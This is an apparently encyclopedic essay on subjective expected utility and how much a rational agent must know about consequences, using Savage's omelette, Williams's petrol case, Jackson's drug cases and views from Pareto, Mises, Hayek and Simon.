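# Rational choice without knowledge of consequences: what subjective expected utility assumes about the agent

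## Expected utility and four meanings of "knowing the consequences"

Subjective expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophical decision theory, of how a person should choose without knowing how things will turn out. Under this theory, a choice is rational when no available alternative has a higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The probabilities and values are the agent's own, so two people can face the same choice, act differently, and both maximize expected utility.

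Bradley (2017), in *Decision Problems*, traces the expected utility principle to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century and its first derivation from axioms to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. Most later work builds on the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, and his book, *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), is still in use. Savage noted that one could read his theory as a rough prediction of how people behave, but he cared more about using it to check his own decisions for consistency, much as one uses logic to check one's own beliefs. This second, normative reading is the relevant one here.

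The definition leaves open how much an agent must know about the consequences of its acts. Utility attaches to what the agent ends up with, so an agent who maximizes expected utility must have some idea of what its acts lead to. If it had to know exactly what would happen, it could almost never choose rationally, and a theory of choice under uncertainty would have no use. But an agent with no idea what any act might do would have nothing to average. The interesting positions lie between these extremes, and we need a few terms to distinguish them.

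### The terms and the formula

A *state* is a way the world might be, described fully enough to settle what each available act would lead to. Exactly one state is true, and the agent usually does not know which. Savage's examples range from whether a particular egg is rotten to the entire history of the universe, past and future. He thought that in practice people do better with small worlds limited to the problem at hand.

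A *consequence* is what the agent ends up with, described in every respect it cares about. (Many later authors write "outcome" instead.) The theory doesn't require the agent to be selfish. For Savage, consequences can include money and health, but also the well-being of other people, the approval of friends and the will of God, if the agent cares about them.

An *act* is something the agent may choose. Savage also used the word in a technical sense, for a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so he counted two acts with the same consequences in every state as one. An *option* is an act under the description the agent uses when weighing it, such as "take the bus" or "break the egg into the bowl". That description may be much less definite than a function.

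The agent's *credence* in a state is its degree of belief that the state is the true one, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Its credences over a complete list of mutually exclusive states add up to 1.

*Utility* is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers a consequence. To show how it differs from money, R. A. Briggs, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, cites Bernoulli's example of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man might sensibly buy the ticket, while a pauper might sensibly refuse it. Ranking the consequences is not enough to determine which act has the higher expected utility. Suppose rain has probability 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for staying dry with free hands. Taking the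 umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the consequences stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Briggs concludes that the distances between utilities must be meaningful as well as their order. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and changing either leaves every comparison between acts the same.

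With these pieces in place, the *subjective expected utility* (SEU) of an act f is

SEU(f) = Σₛ P(s) · u(f(s))

where P(s) is the agent's credence in state s, f(s) is the consequence of the act in that state, and u gives the utility of that consequence. To compute it, take each state in turn, find what the act would yield there, multiply the utility of that by the credence in the state, and add up the results. A rational agent picks an act for which the sum is as large as any other act's.

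Savage derived the formula from axioms about preference. He used a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. In Savage's version, the preferences themselves determine a probability distribution over the states (Gaifman and Liu 2018, *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*).

### Savage's omelette

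The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory is the main rival to Savage's, remarked in *Savage's Omelet* (1977) that Savage's book contains only one example. In it, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg, which may be rotten, still in its shell. The cook must use the sixth egg in this omelette or waste it. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to inspect it, or throw it away unopened.

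Savage described the six possible consequences in words, without assigning them utilities. The utilities below are one reasonable choice. The last column gives each act's expected utility for a cook whose credence that the egg is rotten is 0.05.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten | SEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette: 10 | No omelette, five good eggs ruined: 0 | 9.5 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 | 8.9 |
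| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted: 6 | Five-egg omelette: 8 | 6.1 |

The first figure is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, and the other two are calculated the same way. This cook should use the bowl, even though doing so can lead to the worst consequence in the table.

A more suspicious cook should choose differently. If r is the cook's credence that the egg is rotten, the expected utility is 10 − 10r for the bowl, 9 − 2r for the saucer, and 6 + 2r for throwing the egg away. The saucer is best between r = 1/8, where 10 − 10r = 9 − 2r, and r = 3/4, where 9 − 2r = 6 + 2r. Above 3/4, the cook should throw the egg away without looking. Three cooks with identical tastes and identical eggs can therefore make three different choices and all maximize expected utility.

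The calculation uses the same credences for every row of the table. This works for the egg, because nothing the cook does now will make it rotten or fresh. It works less well for problems like smoking, where a smoker's habits affect how long the smoker lives. Jeffrey built his theory partly to deal with such problems.

### Four things an agent might know

Ask whether the cook "knows the consequences" and the answer depends on which of four things the question is about:

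- (a) what will in fact result from each act;
- (b) the true chances of each result;
- (c) what each act would yield in each state;
- (d) the full list of possible states, acts and consequences.

Standard theory plainly does without (a) and (b). The dispute over the formal theory concerns (c) and (d).

The cook in the example does not know what will in fact result from using the bowl, because that depends on the egg. The calculation went through regardless. If the egg turns out to be rotten and the omelette is lost, the arithmetic was still correct and the bowl still had the highest expected utility by the cook's lights. (Whether the choice was also a rational one depends on whether we judge it by what the cook believed, by what the evidence supported or by the facts, and philosophers disagree about that.)

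In the example, the cook can choose whether to find out what will result. Suppose a neighbour could tell the cook for free whether the egg was good. The cook would use the bowl if it was and throw the egg away if it was not, for an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9. That is 0.4 more than the bowl offers without the neighbour's help. The saucer gives the cook the same information, but having to wash it lowers utility by one unit, which is more than the information is worth at this credence. The information is worth more than one unit when r is between 1/8 and 3/4, the same range in which the saucer has the highest expected utility. So an agent can take its ignorance of what will happen into account when choosing, and it would make little sense to demand that the agent remove the ignorance first.

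The agent also does not need to know (b), the true chances, which people often confuse with credences. Suppose one egg in five from this farm is rotten and the cook does not know it. By the true chances, the saucer has an expected utility of 8.6 and the bowl 8. By the cook's credence of 0.05, the bowl still has the higher expected utility, so it maximizes subjective expected utility, because P in the formula stands for credence. The cook does not need to be confident about the farm's rate of rotten eggs either. A cook who thinks rates of 2 in 100 and 8 in 100 are equally likely can average them to get 0.05.

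Savage chose this deliberately. He argued that if probabilities are facts about repeatable processes, then the probability that this particular egg is rotten is either meaningless or simply 1 or 0, and neither helps the cook. He took probability to measure a particular person's confidence, and he allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence might differ. Briggs points out that the mathematics also allows the formula to use chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. But someone who put chances into the formula would need to know them to use it, and the theory would no longer be subjective in the sense at issue.

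Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, give the example of a mountaineer who may have excellent weather statistics for the region but still cannot simply read off from them the probability of a storm on the day she wants to climb. She has to decide how far to trust the data and whether they apply to that day. The standard theory requires her to arrive at some credence of her own. Some philosophers think that evidence can be too thin to support any single number, and they represent such an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions. That is a real objection to the standard theory, but having no definite credence is different from not knowing the chances.

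Meaning (c), knowing what each act would yield in each state, is harder to deal with. The omelette table has an entry in every cell and the formula contains the term f(s), so an agent who computes an expected utility seems to need every entry. Savage raised the difficulty himself. Suppose a cook does not know whether one rotten egg is enough to spoil a six-egg omelette. The cook can still consider the option "break it into the bowl", but that option could be either of two functions, one that gives a ruined omelette if the egg is rotten and one that gives an edible omelette. Since Savage identified acts with functions, a cook who cannot fill in the cell does not know which act is available.

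Savage thought this problem could easily be solved by counting the culinary question as part of the state. This gives four states, one for each combination of egg and answer, and the cook's ignorance about the act becomes ordinary uncertainty about the world. He said it seemed obvious that this works in general, though he granted that a thorough analysis might not be trivial.

Bradley doubts that people like us can usually carry it out. He describes someone choosing between walking to an appointment and taking a bus that may meet heavy traffic. The entry for "bus, heavy traffic" says that the person arrives late and pays for a ticket. It doesn't specify whether they are late enough to lose the appointment, and a finer description would leave something else unspecified. In some cases, there may be no consequence to fill in. Briggs gives the example of an agent who turns down a bet on a coin,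 which is then never tossed. If the world is not deterministic, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed, and then no amount of knowledge would supply the missing consequence. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent needs only probabilities for the consequences, given that it performs the act. So the disagreement over (c) is about whether an agent can always turn ignorance about its acts into uncertainty about states, and whether it needs to.

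The difficulty with (d) is that an agent can know every entry in its table and still have the wrong table. A cook who has never heard that stale eggs float is missing an act, testing the egg in water. A cook who has never heard of salmonella is missing a state, in which the egg smells fine but the omelette makes everyone ill. Decision theorists call this *unawareness*. It differs from thinking a possibility improbable, because the cooks have not thought of these possibilities at all.

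How badly it damages the theory depends on whose list of states and consequences goes into the formula. Steele and Stefánsson observe that Savage's theory is compatible with at least three answers: everything logically possible, everything an outside modeller recognizes, or everything the agent itself recognizes. The last fits best if the theory is meant to describe the agent's own reasoning. On that reading, the agent can maximize expected utility over the possibilities it has in mind, without needing the full list.

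That settles the case of the cook who suspects nothing, since possibilities that have never crossed the cook's mind cannot affect the cook's reasoning. But many agents suspect that they have missed something. A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen may be fairly sure that the list of things that can go wrong with an omelette is incomplete, and may reasonably want to allow for that before cracking the egg. To use the formula, this cook would have to add a column for whatever is missing, then choose a credence for the column and a utility for each act's unknown consequence in it. Whether any reasoning could support those numbers is still disputed.

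## Judging a choice by beliefs, by evidence or by facts

Suppose the cook breaks the sixth egg into the bowl, and it is rotten and ruins the omelette. Whether the cook chose well depends on the standard, and philosophers have used three. A choice is right by the *belief-relative* standard if it is the best one given what the agent believes. It is right by the *evidence-relative* standard if it is best given what the agent's evidence supports, even if the agent never drew that conclusion. It is right by the *fact-relative* standard if it is best given the facts, even if nobody could have known them.

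The names come from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who used them for senses of the word "wrong". In the version that The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters* quotes, an act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense were the agent's beliefs about the relevant facts true. This definition does not quite fit expected utility, because a cook whose credence is 0.05 does not simply believe that the egg is good, and no facts would make that credence true. Sepielli (2012), in *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance*, therefore lists a credence-relative sense of "ought" next to the sense for outright belief. Here "belief-relative" covers both, so for an uncertain agent the belief-relative standard is the SEU formula with the agent's own credences. The evidence-relative standard is the same formula with the probabilities that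 the evidence supports.

The general idea of maximizing an expectation does not specify which probabilities to use. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood assumes that some probability function should guide a rational agent at each moment, but deliberately leaves open which one.

The Philosophers' Magazine also raises a doubt about judging an act "given only" some limited body of information. For example, knowing only that someone made a promise doesn't tell us whether they ought to keep it, because that depends on whether they made it under duress and on what else is at stake. This is less of a worry for expected utility, because the cook assigns credences across every state in the table, so judging an act within the table requires no further facts.

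### One egg and three verdicts

Suppose again that the cook's credence that the egg is rotten is 0.05. The carton is well past its date, and someone who took that seriously would put the probability at 0.2. The egg is in fact rotten. With the same utilities as before, each of the three standards gives a different answer.

| Standard | Probability that the egg is rotten | Bowl | Saucer | Throw away | Best act |
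|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-relative | 0.05 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 6.1 | Bowl |
| Evidence-relative | 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 6.4 | Saucer |
| Fact-relative | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 | Throw away |

One could also judge the cook by the true chances. If 40 in 100 eggs from this batch are rotten, the bowl has an expected utility of 6 and the saucer 8.2. A cook who uses the bowl gives up 2.2 units, and would keep losing about that much per omelette, on average, for as long as the batch and the overconfidence lasted. That loss is an excellent reason to want better credences, but it doesn't show that the cook handled the existing ones badly. A cook who followed the evidence would put the chance of a rotten egg at 20 in 100, half its true value, but would lose nothing by the error, because the saucer is the best choice anywhere between 1/8 and 3/4. For anyone who shares Savage's doubts about the chances of single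 eggs, judging by the chances, where it means anything, would be the same as judging by the facts.

Under uncertainty, success is neither necessary nor sufficient for a choice to be rational. Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, gives the example of an agent who cares only about money, is neutral about risk, and can have either $1 for certain or a one-in-ten chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, but nine times in ten it pays nothing. It would be a fallacy to conclude from a loss that taking the gamble was a mistake, or from a win that it was wise.

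### The man who takes petrol for gin

The best-known example of a sensible choice that rests on a false belief comes from Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams asks whether he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

Williams concluded that the man has no reason to drink the petrol. In his view, wanting something gives a person no reason for an act if the person wrongly believes the act will satisfy that want. He found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. But he also saw some support for the opposite view, because if the man does drink, we can explain what he did by giving his reasons, and the explanation has exactly the form it would have had if the petrol had been gin. Williams added that if the man drinks,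 he is "relative to his false belief, acting rationally".

Both halves of this sound right to most people. Asarnow (2019), in *Internal Reasons and the Boy Who Cried Wolf*, points out that most of us, with the drinker's beliefs and wants, would have taken the sip too, and that a friend who knew what was in the glass would have warned him off it. But it is not obvious that the halves fit together. Gibbons (2010), in *Things That Make Things Reasonable*, makes the difficulty sharp with a case of Parfit's, in which someone falsely believes that their hotel is on fire and can escape by jumping into a canal. Consider three claims:

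1. The guest has no reason to jump.
2. It is rational for the guest to jump.
3. To be rational is to respond to reasons.

On the most natural reading, the claims cannot all be true. If the guest has no reasons to respond to, jumping is not a response to reasons, and by the third claim it is not rational. Parfit later amended the third claim, so that rationality is a response to reasons or *apparent* reasons. Gibbons objects that people who never think about reasons as such would then be incapable of acting rationally. Gibbons prefers to give up the first claim and let reasons depend on the agent's perspective as well. Suppose a thief steals the milk from your fridge overnight and leaves no trace. You want milk and think you have some. According to Gibbons, you have no reason to go to the shop. If you went anyway and bought milk by mistake, that would be lucky but not reasonable.

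This is a real disagreement, but it is about the word "reason". Williams, Parfit and Gibbons all think that someone who acts sensibly on a false belief acts rationally. SEU defines rational choice, so its definition can stand however the argument about reasons is resolved.

The petrol case also leaves open whether we should judge the man's choice by his beliefs or by his evidence. We naturally imagine that his evidence supports his false belief, because a barman he trusts has handed him a clear liquid in the usual glass. The two differ if the glass reeks of petrol but the man, who has talked himself into a drink, stays sure that it is gin. He still acts rationally relative to his belief, but far fewer people would call him rational without qualification.

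### The drug that the doctor knows is not the best

In the petrol case the agent at least believes that his act will turn out best. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, described a case showing that a rational choice is not simply one that the agent believes will turn out best.

Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve the condition without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. Suppose a complete cure is worth 10, relief 7, no change 0 and death −1,000, and treat the relief from drug A as certain. Drug A then has an expected utility of 7, while drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495.

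Jill should obviously prescribe drug A, but she already knows that either B or C is in fact the best choice. So "rational" cannot mean "best in fact" or "believed to turn out best". The result hardly depends on the numbers, since drug A comes out ahead as long as death is worth less than 4, and nobody thinks that dying is nearly as good as having a milder rash.

The omelette example has the same structure on a smaller scale. Breaking the egg into the bowl is one unit better than breaking it into the saucer if the egg is good, and throwing it away is one unit better if it is rotten. A cook who sensibly chooses the saucer therefore knows that one of the other acts would have been better.

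A rational agent has to consider how much better or worse each act might be, so it shouldn't simply choose the act most likely to turn out best. In Jackson's second case, drug X has a 90% chance of curing the patient and a 10% chance of killing him, while drug Y has a 50% chance of a cure and no bad side effects. If the two drugs work independently of each other, X has a 90% chance of doing at least as well as Y, while Y has only a 55% chance of doing at least as well as X. But with the utilities above, X has an expected utility of 9 − 100 = −91 and Y has 5. Here the exact utilities matter, because X would be the better choice if death had a utility above −40. Sepielli gives a more extreme example, in which one act has a 0.51 chance of a value of 100 and a 0.49 chance of a value of minus one million, and another is certain to yield 99. The gamble is more likely to turn out best, but it would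 be foolish to take it.

Zimmerman (2006), in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, similarly sorts theories of moral obligation by whether people ought to maximize actual value, maximize expected value, or do what they think will maximize actual value. Zimmerman rejects the first and third views and defends a refined version of the expected-value view.

Someone who thinks that obligation depends on the facts has a reply, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* states well. A conscientious person normally avoids what she knows to be wrong because she can find an alternative that isn't. Jill can't, so she may knowingly choose a wrong act for fear of choosing a much worse one. I don't think anything in the drug case refutes this as a view about wrongness. But to follow it, Jill must weigh how bad each act might be by how likely it is to be that bad,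 as an expected-value theory requires. The fact-relative view can still define which acts are wrong, but Jill has to use another method to choose between them.

### The argument from guidance

These cases show that the fact-relative standard gives the wrong account of rational choice, but they do not explain why. The usual explanation is that a standard of rationality has to guide people:

1. A standard of rational choice must be one that an agent can use in choosing.
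2. An agent cannot use facts that it does not have.
3. So what it is rational for an agent to choose depends on the agent's own perspective.

Jackson said that a guide to action must in some sense be present to the agent's mind, and that we need "a story from the inside of an agent". Schroeder (2022), in *Rationality in Retrospect*, sets out a similar argument based on blame. We rightly blame people for irrational choices, but only if they were in a position to know that the choices were irrational. If rationality depended on things outside them, they would sometimes not be in a position to know this. So rationality does not depend on such things.

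Many good standards can't be used to guide action. We can use a stopwatch to find out who ran the fastest race, but it won't help anyone decide how to run. Peter Railton, whom Jackson was answering, held that actual consequences can determine which acts are right, while how people should decide is an empirical question. This separation makes sense for rightness but is much less attractive for rationality. If actual consequences determined what was rational, Jill would count as irrational for prescribing the only drug a sane doctor would prescribe.

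Expected utility may not be very usable either. Fred Feldman (2006) argues that utilitarians who move from actual to expected utility, because nobody can work out the actual utility of an act, still face the same objection. To apply the formula in full, Jill would have to list every treatment and every possible result, assign each result a utility and a probability, and calculate the expected utility of each treatment while the patient waits. If "usable" means that people can carry out the calculation, the premise counts against SEU as well. A defender of the argument should make the weaker demand that the standard depend only on things that can influence the agent's choice.

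An agent can follow a rule about facts it lacks, although those facts are useless to it in one sense. A fact that has had no effect on the man at the bar cannot stop him from drinking, but he can still follow the rule "if it's gin, drink it". He follows it badly, because he is wrong about what is in the glass, but he is not unsure what to do. Sepielli makes this point against Jackson. Someone who is certain which act will have the best results can simply do it, even though they may be wrong. Someone who is unsure needs a different kind of rule, like Jill, whose beliefs point towards two incompatible prescriptions. On Sepielli's view, "a divided mind" gets in the way of guidance, but mere ignorance does not.

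The rule Jill needs also doesn't have to mention her own mind. When people think "it's probably going to rain, so I ought to bring an umbrella", their thought is about the rain. In the SEU formula, P(s) stands for the agent's credence in s, but the agent can act on that credence without inspecting it, reporting it as a number or having any beliefs about it.

The argument from blame assumes that an agent always has access to its own perspective, but the philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that it does not. Every mental condition has borderline cases. Williamson thinks that to know you are in a condition, you must be able to rule out very similar cases in which you are not, and someone who is only just in the condition can't do that. So there is no mental condition, except perhaps uninteresting ones, that people in it are always in a position to recognize.

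In the omelette example, a cook with a credence of 0.126 that the egg is rotten should use the saucer, while a cook with a credence of 0.124 should use the bowl. No cook can tell these states of mind apart, so this one is not in a position to know which act maximizes expected utility by the cook's own credences. A mistake here would be harmless, since at 0.126 the two acts differ by less than a hundredth of a unit. But people also make larger mistakes, such as thinking they are calm about a risk that terrifies them, or being sure they read a label they only glanced at. If the possibility of error ruled out judging a choice by facts about eggs, it would also rule out judging it by facts about the cook's beliefs and evidence, and rationality would have nothing left to depend on.

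Williamson and others have concluded that rationality may depend on things outside the agent after all, and in particular on what the agent *knows*. Nobody can know something false, so on this view the drinker's belief that he has gin does not count in favour of drinking. (He may know other things that do, such as that the bar is a good one and the glass looks right.)

Schroeder accepts Williamson's conclusion about self-knowledge but defends the perspective-dependent view in another way. Schroeder argues that judgements of rationality are mainly useful when we look back. A poker player who called with the odds in their favour, and lost, resolves to call again next time. The player sets luck aside and assesses how well they played with the information they had. That kind of review helps us tune our habits of choice, and we can tune only what goes on inside us. Our beliefs can contribute to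 a well-tuned choice whether or not we know we have them.

Treating rationality as good performance seems a better foundation than guidance, because it doesn't require people to be perfect judges of their own minds. But it doesn't support only the belief-relative standard, since a poker player can also improve at noticing what opponents do and drawing the right conclusions from it. On this view, someone who forms beliefs carelessly has performed badly at some stage.

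### Unreasonable beliefs

Take a cook who is certain, on the strength of a dream, that eggs cannot go bad on a Tuesday. On Tuesdays this cook breaks everything into the bowl, whatever it smells like, and by the belief-relative standard the choice is rational. With strange enough beliefs, it seems, any act at all could come out as rational, and the standard would excuse everyone. (Whether it then excludes anything that an observer could detect is a separate question, about testing.)

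The standard reply is that we judge a belief separately from the choice based on it. The cook's belief about Tuesdays is ridiculous, but given that belief, the bowl is the right choice. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a similar failure in someone who notices a label saying that a sweet is poisonous to infants, fails to draw the obvious conclusion, and kindly leaves a baby to enjoy it. This person's mistake was in forming the belief that the sweet is harmless, not in their aims or in the step from that belief to letting the baby have it.

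Keeping the appraisals apart shows what needs fixing. The Tuesday cook needs a better theory of eggs, and a lesson in weighing utilities would not help. Suppose another cook has a credence of 0.05 when the evidence supports 0.2, and uses the saucer on a whim. This act is right by the evidence-relative standard, but the cook arrived at it through two errors that happened to cancel and may not do so next time: a credence that was too low and a choice that didn't fit it.

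A choice can be rational without being excusable. Asarnow imagines Philippa, a bank robber who realizes that the robbery will fail unless she shoots the guard, and who shoots him. The shooting makes sense given her goals and beliefs, but no one would offer this as a defence in court. Similarly, a driver who is sure, without grounds, that his brakes work may choose consistently with that belief when he sets off, but we can still blame him for holding it and for not having had the car checked.

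Supporters of the evidence-relative standard can fairly answer that this is not how people use the word. If someone jumps out of a window because they believe, on the basis of a dream, that the building is on fire, hardly anyone would say that the act was rational and only the belief was irrational. The examples that make belief-relative verdicts look natural tend to involve reasonable beliefs. In Gibbons's reverse version of the milk case, an intruder secretly puts milk in your fridge after you have checked and found none. Going to the shop is then plainly reasonable, but it would be less plainly so if you had never checked.

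One possible compromise is to judge people by an idealized version of their beliefs, for instance one that is consistent and coherent. Asarnow notes that those who tie rationality to the agent's mind disagree about whether to idealize it or take it as it is. Requiring coherence would rule out the beliefs of a cook who gives "rotten" a probability of 0.05 and "good" a probability of 0.7. It would not rule out those of the Tuesday cook, whose theory may be coherent. To do that, the idealization would have to bring beliefs into line with the evidence, which would in effect make the standard evidence-relative.

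The evidence-relative standard has its own difficulty, because it is unclear what counts as the agent's evidence. If the date is on the back of the carton and the cook never turned it round, the date may or may not be part of her evidence. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes "the evidence available" from "the evidence available to her", but the date could be classed as either. Savage's theory avoids the problem by requiring only coherence. It can be used to assess the choice, while the credences are left to some theory of evidence. That is reasonable, provided nobody takes "maximizes subjective expected utility" as approval of everything the agent did.

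### The case for the facts

The fact-relative standard does better when we consider advice instead of blame. A bystander who knows that the glass contains petrol will tell the man not to drink it. This seems to answer the man's own question, whether to drink what is in the glass, and he will be grateful. If the warning comes too late, he will say that he shouldn't have drunk it, and he won't mean that his beliefs at the time supported abstaining. When people deliberate, they are trying to get the facts right. They also go to some trouble to find things out, which might seem odd if they only wanted to act in line with their present beliefs, since they could do that without looking anything up.

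The point about finding things out is weaker than it looks, because an agent who maximizes SEU already has a motive to learn the facts. The neighbour's free information was worth having even judged by the cook's own beliefs and preferences. The point about advice is harder to deal with, because the bystander says "don't" while knowing that the man's beliefs and evidence favour drinking.

Schroeder handles this by distinguishing the *correct* choice, which depends on the facts, from the *rational* choice, which depends on the agent's information. For example, Amy may keep the contents of one of three envelopes. She knows that the first contains $1,000, and that one of the others contains $1,500 and the other nothing. The $1,500 is in fact in the second envelope, so that is the correct choice, but the rational choice is the first, since each of the others is worth $750 on average. If Amy gambles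 on one of the others, we can blame her for the gamble even as we congratulate her on winning $1,500 or commiserate with her for getting nothing. If the first envelope had held only $200, gambling would have been rational, and we could have congratulated her for taking the second without blaming her.

Amy can prove in advance that the first envelope is incorrect. The $1,500 is in either the second or the third envelope, and whichever one holds it is correct, so the first is not. The proof is sound, but it leaves her in the same position as Jill. It doesn't help her, because it works equally well whether the first envelope holds $1,000 or $200.

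Schroeder argues that there is no fact-relative "ought" of the kind Parfit described, and supports this with a larger version of the case. Xiao has four envelopes. She knows that the first holds $4,000 and that the others hold $5,000, $6,000 and nothing, in some order. A random pick among those three is worth about $3,667 on average, so she thinks she ought to take the first. Ying, who is watching, also knows that the second envelope holds $5,000. The remaining two are worth $3,000 on average given what Ying knows, so Ying thinks Xiao ought to take the second. Zach knows all this and also that the third holds $6,000, so he thinks she ought to take the third.

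Schroeder concludes from Ying's judgement that when we say what someone ought to do, we express our own information, whatever it happens to be. Ying is not judging by Xiao's information, because she knows that Xiao has no idea where the $5,000 is. She is not judging by all the facts either, because she knows that an envelope on the table other than the second contains $6,000. Readers of philosophical examples think they are judging by all the facts because the author has told them everything relevant, which puts them in Zach's position.

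If Schroeder is right, the bystander at the bar is just a better-informed adviser, and no separate standard is needed to explain the warning. The proposal is less convincing for observers who know *less* than the agent, a case that Schroeder leaves open. Suppose an onlooker knows the four amounts but not which envelope any of them is in. On that information, every envelope is worth $3,750 and it makes no difference which one Xiao takes. Yet the sensible advice would be to go by whatever she knows. So her own information does seem to matter to good advice, at least when it is better than the adviser's. None of this affects which choice is rational for Xiao. Ying and Zach would each tell her to take a different envelope, but both can agree that, given what she knows, it would be rational for her to take the first.

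## How economists have tied rationality to true or believed consequences

Economists have also disagreed about whether a rational agent's beliefs need to be true, but most were more interested in explaining what people do or how markets behave than in telling anyone how to choose.

### Logical action and purposeful action

In *The Mind and Society*, the Italian economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto defined a *logical action* as one that connects means to ends both from the standpoint of the person acting and from the standpoint of others who know more. Greek sailors rowed to move their ships and sacrificed to Poseidon for a safe and quick voyage. Pareto pointed out that the sailors saw both as equally logical ways to travel, but he counted only the rowing as a logical action. He called all other actions non-logical, and warned that this did not mean illogical.

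Pareto's test, which requires a better-informed observer, is slightly weaker than the fact-relative standard because it relies on the best knowledge anyone has. He held that all human knowledge is subjective, including the observer's, and that if we ever found out that sacrifices do help ships along, we would have to reclassify them. The test also differs from the evidence-relative standard, because the sailors may have had decent evidence for sacrificing. People they trusted recommended it, and most ships that sacrificed presumably arrived.

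Pareto also required more of a logical action than a suitable means: its outcome had to be what the agent was after. Employers under free competition cut wages to make more profit, but because their rivals do the same, prices fall for consumers instead. Since the employers weren't aiming for this, Pareto counted their wage-cutting as partly non-logical, though he counted the same measure as logical for a monopolist. The distinction may be useful in sociology, but it is a poor test of whether a choice is rational. An employer could foresee the fall in prices and still do best by cutting wages, because being the only one not to cut them would be worse.

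The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1949), in *Human Action*, judges rationality only from the agent's own standpoint. He describes a peasant who wants a rich crop and might perform magical rites, go on a pilgrimage, light a candle to a saint or use more fertilizer. Mises counts each of these as action in the full sense because the peasant believes it will work. He also considers doctors who treated cancer a century earlier with methods since abandoned to have been badly instructed but not irrational. He expects doctors a hundred years later to be "more efficient but not more rational".

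Mises did require some idea of cause and effect, since a person who sees no causal connection between anything they could do and what they want cannot act. He once wrote that the person must *know* the connection, which is hard to reconcile with the candle. The most natural reading is that people need some causal belief to act, but that the belief must be true for them to succeed. Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that every action rests on a definite idea about causal relations, and that this idea may be wrong. The idea can also be incomplete, since someone who knows only that A leads to B in 70 cases out of 100 can act on that.

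So for Mises, as in SEU, an agent can choose rationally on a false belief. But Mises reached this conclusion by calling every purposeful action rational, which makes the phrase "rational action" redundant. For him, the opposite of action is a bodily reaction, such as the response of the organs to a poison. SEU is stricter. The cook with a credence of 0.05 who uses the saucer on a whim gives up 0.6 units of expected utility, which is a mistake under SEU, though Mises would not call it one.

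### One person's data and everyone's data

Friedrich Hayek argued in his lecture "Economics and Knowledge" (1937), which Buchanan and Thirlby (1973) reprinted in *L.S.E. Essays on Cost*, that economists had started to require true beliefs without noticing. He traced this to two uses of the word "data". When economists analyse one person's choice, the data are the facts as that person believes them to be. A plan based on false beliefs can still be consistent, and the person could carry it out under some conceivable course of events. When economists analyse a whole society, they use the same word for objective facts that everybody supposedly shares.

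Hayek illustrates equilibrium with the example of house-building. Brickmakers, plumbers and other suppliers each produce materials for some number of houses, while buyers save up to purchase some number. If the numbers match, everyone may be able to carry out their plans, and Hayek would say the plans are in equilibrium. If the brickmakers are preparing for 100 houses and the buyers are saving for 60, someone's plan must fail whatever else happens. Even matching plans can fail later, for example if a fire destroys the timber. On this account, equilibrium exists at a given moment when people's plans are compatible, and it lasts as long as events match their shared expectations.

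Correct foresight is therefore part of the definition of equilibrium, not a condition on anyone's rationality. The brickmakers with 40 houses' worth of unsold bricks may still have planned rationally. Equilibrium requires people to be right only about what they will encounter while carrying out their plans. A brickmaker who never learns that there is better clay under the next field can keep using the old clay forever, and nothing will upset the plan.

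Hayek complained that economists usually skipped the question of how people come to be right. They assumed a perfect market in which everyone automatically knows whatever is relevant, and so brought a "quasi-omniscient individual" back into the theory. He thought that to say economies tend towards equilibrium was to make an empirical claim that people's expectations become more accurate over time. He admitted that economists still knew little about when and how this happens.

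### Too much to know and too much to compute

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon questioned whether anyone could have all the beliefs that the standard theory needs, an issue that comes before whether those beliefs are true. According to Simon's 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the theory requires an agent to specify every possible outcome exactly, leaving no room for unanticipated consequences, and to rank any two outcomes. The agent must also attach definite probabilities to the outcomes of each alternative, unless it knows those outcomes for certain. Simon saw no evidence that people make these computations, or could make them, in choices of any complexity.

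Simon suggested that people simplify instead. In the middle of a chess game, there are roughly 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves (eight by each player). By looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, Simon cut the number to fewer than 100 in the two positions he tried. Someone selling a house can also decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, without estimating the probability of every later offer. Simon called searching until an option is good enough *satisficing*.

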